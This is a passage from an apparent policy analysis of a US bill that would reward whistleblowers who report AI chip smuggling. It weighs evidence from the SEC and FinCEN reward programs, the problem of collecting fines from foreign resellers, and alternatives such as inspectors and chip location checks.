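- **FDD Action**, a group that lobbies for a hard line on China, urged committee members to vote for H.R. 6322. It predicted that the program would "dramatically expand" BIS's ability to detect smuggling networks.
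- **Americans for Responsible Innovation**, an AI policy advocacy group, endorsed the bill as a way to strengthen enforcement and crack down on smuggling, according to Rocco, in *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.
- **The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy** supports a reward program because insiders can see what inspectors miss, though it wants changes to the text.

### The missing opponents

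The only recorded vote against the bill came in the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April. The committee's summary gives the tally without names, and no member appears to have publicly explained the vote.

Chipmakers and their trade associations do not appear to have taken a public position on the bill either, though they have been vocal about other chip legislation. The July report that Banks reposted described "significant opposition in the tech industry" to the other three bills. At the December 3 hearing, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, an earlier chip bill by Banks. Huang acknowledged at the hearing that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

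In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argued for a defense bill that does not harm the AI chip industry. If "clean" means free of all chip measures, the bill would also have to exclude the whistleblower program, but that is an objection to putting the program in the defense bill, not to paying whistleblowers.

The usual objections to chip bills apply only weakly to this one. Some of President Trump's supporters attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act for undermining his authority, Axios reported, but the whistleblower bill leaves every licensing decision with his administration. After the April committee votes, Bloomberg Law expected objections from the White House and industry in *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026), but the concerns they had already raised were about limits on chipmaking tools. The Chinese government's July protest, which Chow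 (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, was a response to the plan to put the three other bills in the defense bill.

Exporters have reasons to dislike the whistleblower bill. More tips could lead to more investigations and larger fines, and employees could sue over retaliation. But a company that objected publicly would risk looking as if it had something to hide, and lobbyists may have focused on the bills that threatened sales directly. In either case, opposition could still appear if the bill came close to a House vote.

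The Commerce Department's position matters more because it would have to run the program and meet its deadlines, but neither the department nor the White House appears to have said whether it supports the bill. Senators may be able to ask Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at a December 17 hearing on Nvidia chips in China.

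## Would rewards expose more chip smuggling?

Rewards would probably bring BIS useful tips about large companies with money in the United States. They would do less against small resellers abroad, which often handle the smuggled chips but may never pay a fine. The evidence is indirect because it comes mostly from corporate fraud cases, where the government can usually find the wrongdoer and make it pay.

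### The argument for paying insiders

Grunewald made the case for the program in the online publication Lawfare in June 2025. Insiders have evidence that BIS lacks, but reporting it can end their careers, so most have good reason to keep quiet. A large enough reward could outweigh that risk. Several smuggling deals reported in 2024 were worth more than $100 million each, so a tip about one of them might have earned tens of millions of dollars.

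Fines would also pay for the program. If tips led to penalties that BIS would otherwise have missed, the program could bring in more money than it costs. Grunewald also expects rewards to deter violations. A smuggling operation needs warehouse workers, drivers and bookkeepers, and a reward gives each of them a reason to report it. Legitimate exporters would have more reason to check their customers if they feared that their own staff might report them.

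The article opens with the example of Merrill Lynch, which had used customers' money for its own trading. Insiders reported the firm to the SEC, and it paid $415 million in 2016. Two years later the SEC awarded three whistleblowers a total of $83 million, about a fifth of the settlement. The insiders had good evidence, but it also mattered that Merrill Lynch could pay.

### The SEC's record

By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion. Because awards are 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, Grunewald infers that whistleblowers had helped bring in between $7 billion and $22 billion. The law firm Greenberg Traurig cites an earlier count of $1.3 billion in awards on more than $6 billion in penalties. At that ratio, $2.2 billion in awards would correspond to around $10 billion in penalties. The SEC would have collected some of this anyway, since it also rewards people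 who help with investigations already under way.

The latest full figures, from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), show about 27,000 tips and just over $60 million awarded to 48 people that year. Payments rebounded in fiscal 2026 to more than $158 million across 65 awards, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). Smoak's law firm represents whistleblowers and so has a financial interest in such programs, but these numbers come from the SEC.

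Very few tips lead to an award. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. Without those, there were about 15,000 tips and 48 awards, or roughly one award for every 300 tips. This is only a rough guide to the odds, because awards are usually for tips from earlier years. People who apply for an award after a successful case do better. The SEC granted awards to 48 applicants that year and denied 275, a success rate of about 15 percent.

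BIS would have much less money to share than the SEC. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, while the median annual total of export penalties since 2011 is about $29 million. Even if whistleblower cases produced all $29 million, awards in a typical year would total $2.9 million to $8.7 million. A single case on the scale of TSMC's would pay far more, so a BIS program might go years between large awards.

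### Do rewards change behavior?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, more than either auditors or the SEC. To see whether money mattered, the researchers compared health care with other industries. The government pays many health care bills, so employees in the industry who discover fraud can often sue under the False Claims Act and keep part of what the government recovers. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent in other industries.

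That is a large difference, though health care is unusual in other ways, and the sample includes only detected frauds. The study also supports Grunewald's point about careers. In 82 percent of cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their duties significantly changed.

In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) compared companies for which the SEC's whistleblower rewards were new with companies that had already faced similar rewards under state laws because state pension funds owned their shares. After the SEC program began, the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12 to 22 percent in the first group relative to the second.

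It is unclear how far this applies to smugglers. A listed company can stop cheating on its accounts and stay in business, but a shell company that exists to smuggle chips has no other business. Fear of informants might lead its owners to involve fewer people or pay them better, rather than stop. Exporters and server makers are much more like the companies Berger and Lee studied.

### What the Treasury's program already covers

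The Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) runs its own whistleblower reward program. It covers the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to keep records and report suspicious activity; the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for many US sanctions; and two other sanctions laws. FinCEN's *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2026), a rule proposed in April, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in cases that bring in more than $1 million. FinCEN already accepts tips, but it cannot pay awards until the rule is final, according to Freshfields' *FinCEN's Whistleblower Program Takes Shape*.

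The program does not cover the Commerce Department's export controls, as the law firm Debevoise explains in *FinCEN Proposes Whistleblower Program to Encourage Tips on Anti-Money Laundering* (2026). A chip smuggling tip could still qualify if the scheme also broke one of the covered laws, perhaps because the buyer was under US sanctions or a bank had failed to report suspicious payments. The whistleblower might also receive a share of the export penalty, according to a Commerce Department memorandum that Greenberg Traurig cites, but only if the tip leads to a qualifying sanctions or Bank Secrecy Act case.

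Suppose a whistleblower reports that a Malaysian reseller sent $25 million of servers to a Chinese cloud company that is not under sanctions. If no bank broke its reporting duties, FinCEN could not pay an award, however large a fine BIS imposed. A money laundering charge under the general criminal code would not change this, because FinCEN's awards do not cover that statute. If the servers had gone to a sanctioned buyer in Russia, the tip might qualify.

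The gap exists partly because Congress passed ECRA in 2018. Before then, the government brought some export cases under IEEPA, according to Whistleblower Partners' *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). By the time Congress added IEEPA to the Treasury's program in 2022, export cases had their own law, which the program did not cover. Whistleblower Partners is a law firm that represents whistleblowers and stands to gain business from the bill, but its account of the gap agrees with Debevoise's.

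The Justice Department also has a pilot reward program. It added corporate sanctions offenses in 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *Race to Report*, so it may cover some of the same cases.

An insider can already send tips to export control officials through the Treasury's FinCEN. FinCEN shares tips with the Justice Department's export control section, according to its *Whistleblower Program* page. The proposed rule would also let it share them with BIS, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). For an ordinary chip case, the bill would mainly add the reward and its accompanying protections.

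### Who would pay the fine?

Grunewald considers this the hardest objection to answer. Many chip smugglers appear to be small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, with no presence in the United States. Collecting a fine from them may require help from a foreign government with other priorities, and a small firm may be unable to pay. Insiders who expect BIS to collect nothing have little financial reason to report.

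In fiscal 2025 the SEC recognized a whistleblower under its award program who had identified key witnesses and documents and explained complicated transactions to investigators. The SEC made no payment because it had collected no money in the case when it issued the order.

But some of the most serious violations involve companies that can pay fines. TSMC, for example, is foreign but has large business interests in the United States. Grunewald estimates that an insider who reported its production of chips for Huawei could have received more than $150 million, even if the report came after TSMC had made half the chips. A foreign cloud company that needs more US chips or access to US banks also has a reason to settle with BIS.

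Insiders at these companies could also help prove that an exporter knew about a violation, which shipping records rarely show. A salesperson might have kept messages warning a manager about a customer. Rewards should therefore work best for employees of US exporters, server makers, chip manufacturers and large distributors, particularly where managers ignored clear warnings.

A tip about a shell company could still lead to a large award if it helped investigators build a case against the shell's supplier. But the supplier may have been fooled, which would leave only individuals to fine. If a court fined each of the three Super Micro defendants the $1 million maximum for one ECRA violation, a whistleblower's award would be between $300,000 and $900,000, in a case about $2.5 billion of hardware. A civil fine against a company that knowingly took part could be thousands of times larger.

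### Prison terms and seizures

Under the Senate-passed text, a whistleblower whose tip leads only to a prison term or a seizure would probably receive no reward. The Treasury's proposed rule also excludes forfeitures, so the exclusion is not just an oversight in one bill.

Foreign prosecutions create a similar problem. In February 2025, Singaporean authorities arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million to China. If a tip to BIS led to such a case and the United States imposed no fine of its own, the whistleblower would get nothing under any version of the bill.

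BIS could reduce the problem by bringing a civil case alongside the criminal one when someone involved has money. If nobody does, Congress would have to allow awards to be paid from forfeited goods or set aside money for fixed payments.

### Could BIS handle the tips?

BIS would probably receive far fewer tips than the SEC's 27,000 a year, because far fewer people handle controlled exports than buy shares. FinCEN may be a better guide. It receives about 87 tips a year and expects that number to at least double soon after its rule takes effect, according to Debevoise. Even a few hundred tips would be a lot of work for BIS, which would have to judge each one within 60 days.

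Even two people can quickly make the volume of tips hard to manage. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* reports that the SEC's two most prolific tipsters sent about 7,000 tips in fiscal 2023 and 14,000 in fiscal 2024, when they sent more than everyone else combined. The bill's power to bar such people should help, as should the penalty of perjury in the Senate-passed text. Grunewald responds to the staffing problem by arguing that the Fund would pay for more reviewers, though it would start empty.

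People might also stage a violation to report it. Grunewald points out that this would usually lose money. On a $10 million fine, the award would be at most $3 million, so a group that paid the fine and shared the award would be at least $7 million worse off. An employee could profit by tricking an employer into a violation, but Grunewald found no example of this in other successful whistleblower programs.

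### The risk of not being paid

The Senate-passed text makes every award optional, so an insider deciding whether to report has to consider that the Secretary may pay nothing. Congress has already corrected a similar weakness in the Treasury's program. The original January 2021 law allowed awards of up to 30 percent but set no minimum and made payment depend on appropriations. In December 2022, Congress added a 10 percent minimum and a fund to pay the awards.

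Even with a legal right to an award, whistleblowers can't be sure they will be paid. The SEC must pay those who qualify, but it decides who qualifies. According to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, the agency rejected every claim it decided that quarter. Advocates quoted by the outlet, which campaigns for such programs, warned that people would stop sending tips.

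There is little sign of that so far. Tips from everyone except the two prolific tipsters rose from about 11,000 in fiscal 2024 to 15,000 in fiscal 2025, even though payments fell steeply that year. But the SEC has a long record of paying people, including some very large awards. BIS would start without such a record, so a few early refusals could do more harm.

BIS could make awards more predictable by borrowing a rule from the SEC. The SEC normally pays the full 30 percent when that amounts to $5 million or less and the whistleblower has done nothing wrong. FinCEN has proposed a similar rule with a limit of $15 million. Grunewald also warns that few people would risk their careers for a reward that might take ten years to arrive.

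Congress could also let whistleblowers sue violators themselves, as the False Claims Act does. Such suits produced about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion recovered under that law in 2022. Allowing them for chip export violations would make whistleblowers less dependent on BIS, but a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act were unconstitutional, and that ruling went to appeal.

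### Going around the compliance department

Companies worry that employees will take a problem straight to the government before the company has a chance to fix it. The SEC and FinCEN have tried to limit this. The SEC may pay more to people who first report internally, and they can still receive an award if the company then reports the violation itself. FinCEN would make compliance staff and auditors wait 120 days before submitting information, which gives the company time to investigate and disclose the violation.

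The Senate-passed text does less to encourage internal reports, because an employee who reports internally may lose the award if the company then reports to BIS before the employee does. The House text avoids this problem.

Internal reporting is not always wise, though. At Super Micro, where a co-founder is among the accused, an employee who raised concerns with the wrong executive might have given the people involved time to destroy evidence. A good program would encourage internal reports but still pay people who had sound reasons to go directly to BIS.

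### Informants in China and transit countries

US employment law cannot protect a warehouse worker in Shenzhen from arrest. China's counter-espionage law, which the government broadened in 2023, covers giving foreign organizations documents related to national security. A worker in Malaysia or Singapore faces less danger from the state but could still lose their job or face threats from smugglers. Anonymous filing helps only if the tip's details do not reveal who sent it, and in a small company they often would.

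China was among the five foreign countries that sent the SEC the most tips in fiscal 2025. But those tips concerned securities, and reporting a fraud against investors may be less dangerous than helping Washington keep chips out of China. A large award could pay for a move abroad, but it would arrive only after BIS had collected a fine, possibly years after the danger began. The most promising foreign informants may be people who have already left the company or the country.

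### Inspectors and location checks

More inspectors would help in the cases where rewards work least well. An officer in Southeast Asia can visit a small reseller that will never pay a fine, and can ask local authorities to act. But inspectors can check only some sites, and smugglers can prepare for a visit. Inspectors could learn from a tip which warehouse to visit and what to look for. Rewards are a poor substitute for staff, though, because BIS needs people to follow up on tips.

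Location checks, which the Chip Security Act could require, do not need anyone to take the risk of reporting smuggling. A chip's location can be roughly estimated from how quickly it answers a signal from a server at a known place. If the method proved reliable, it could expose diversion by a shell company as easily as by a large company. It would not help with chips that lack the feature, and smugglers would try to defeat it.

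A location check also cannot show who arranged a diversion or whether the exporter knew about it. And it would not reveal that a data center in Malaysia was illegally renting computing power to a Chinese company, because the chips would be where they were supposed to be. An employee who handled the customer's account could report the rental.
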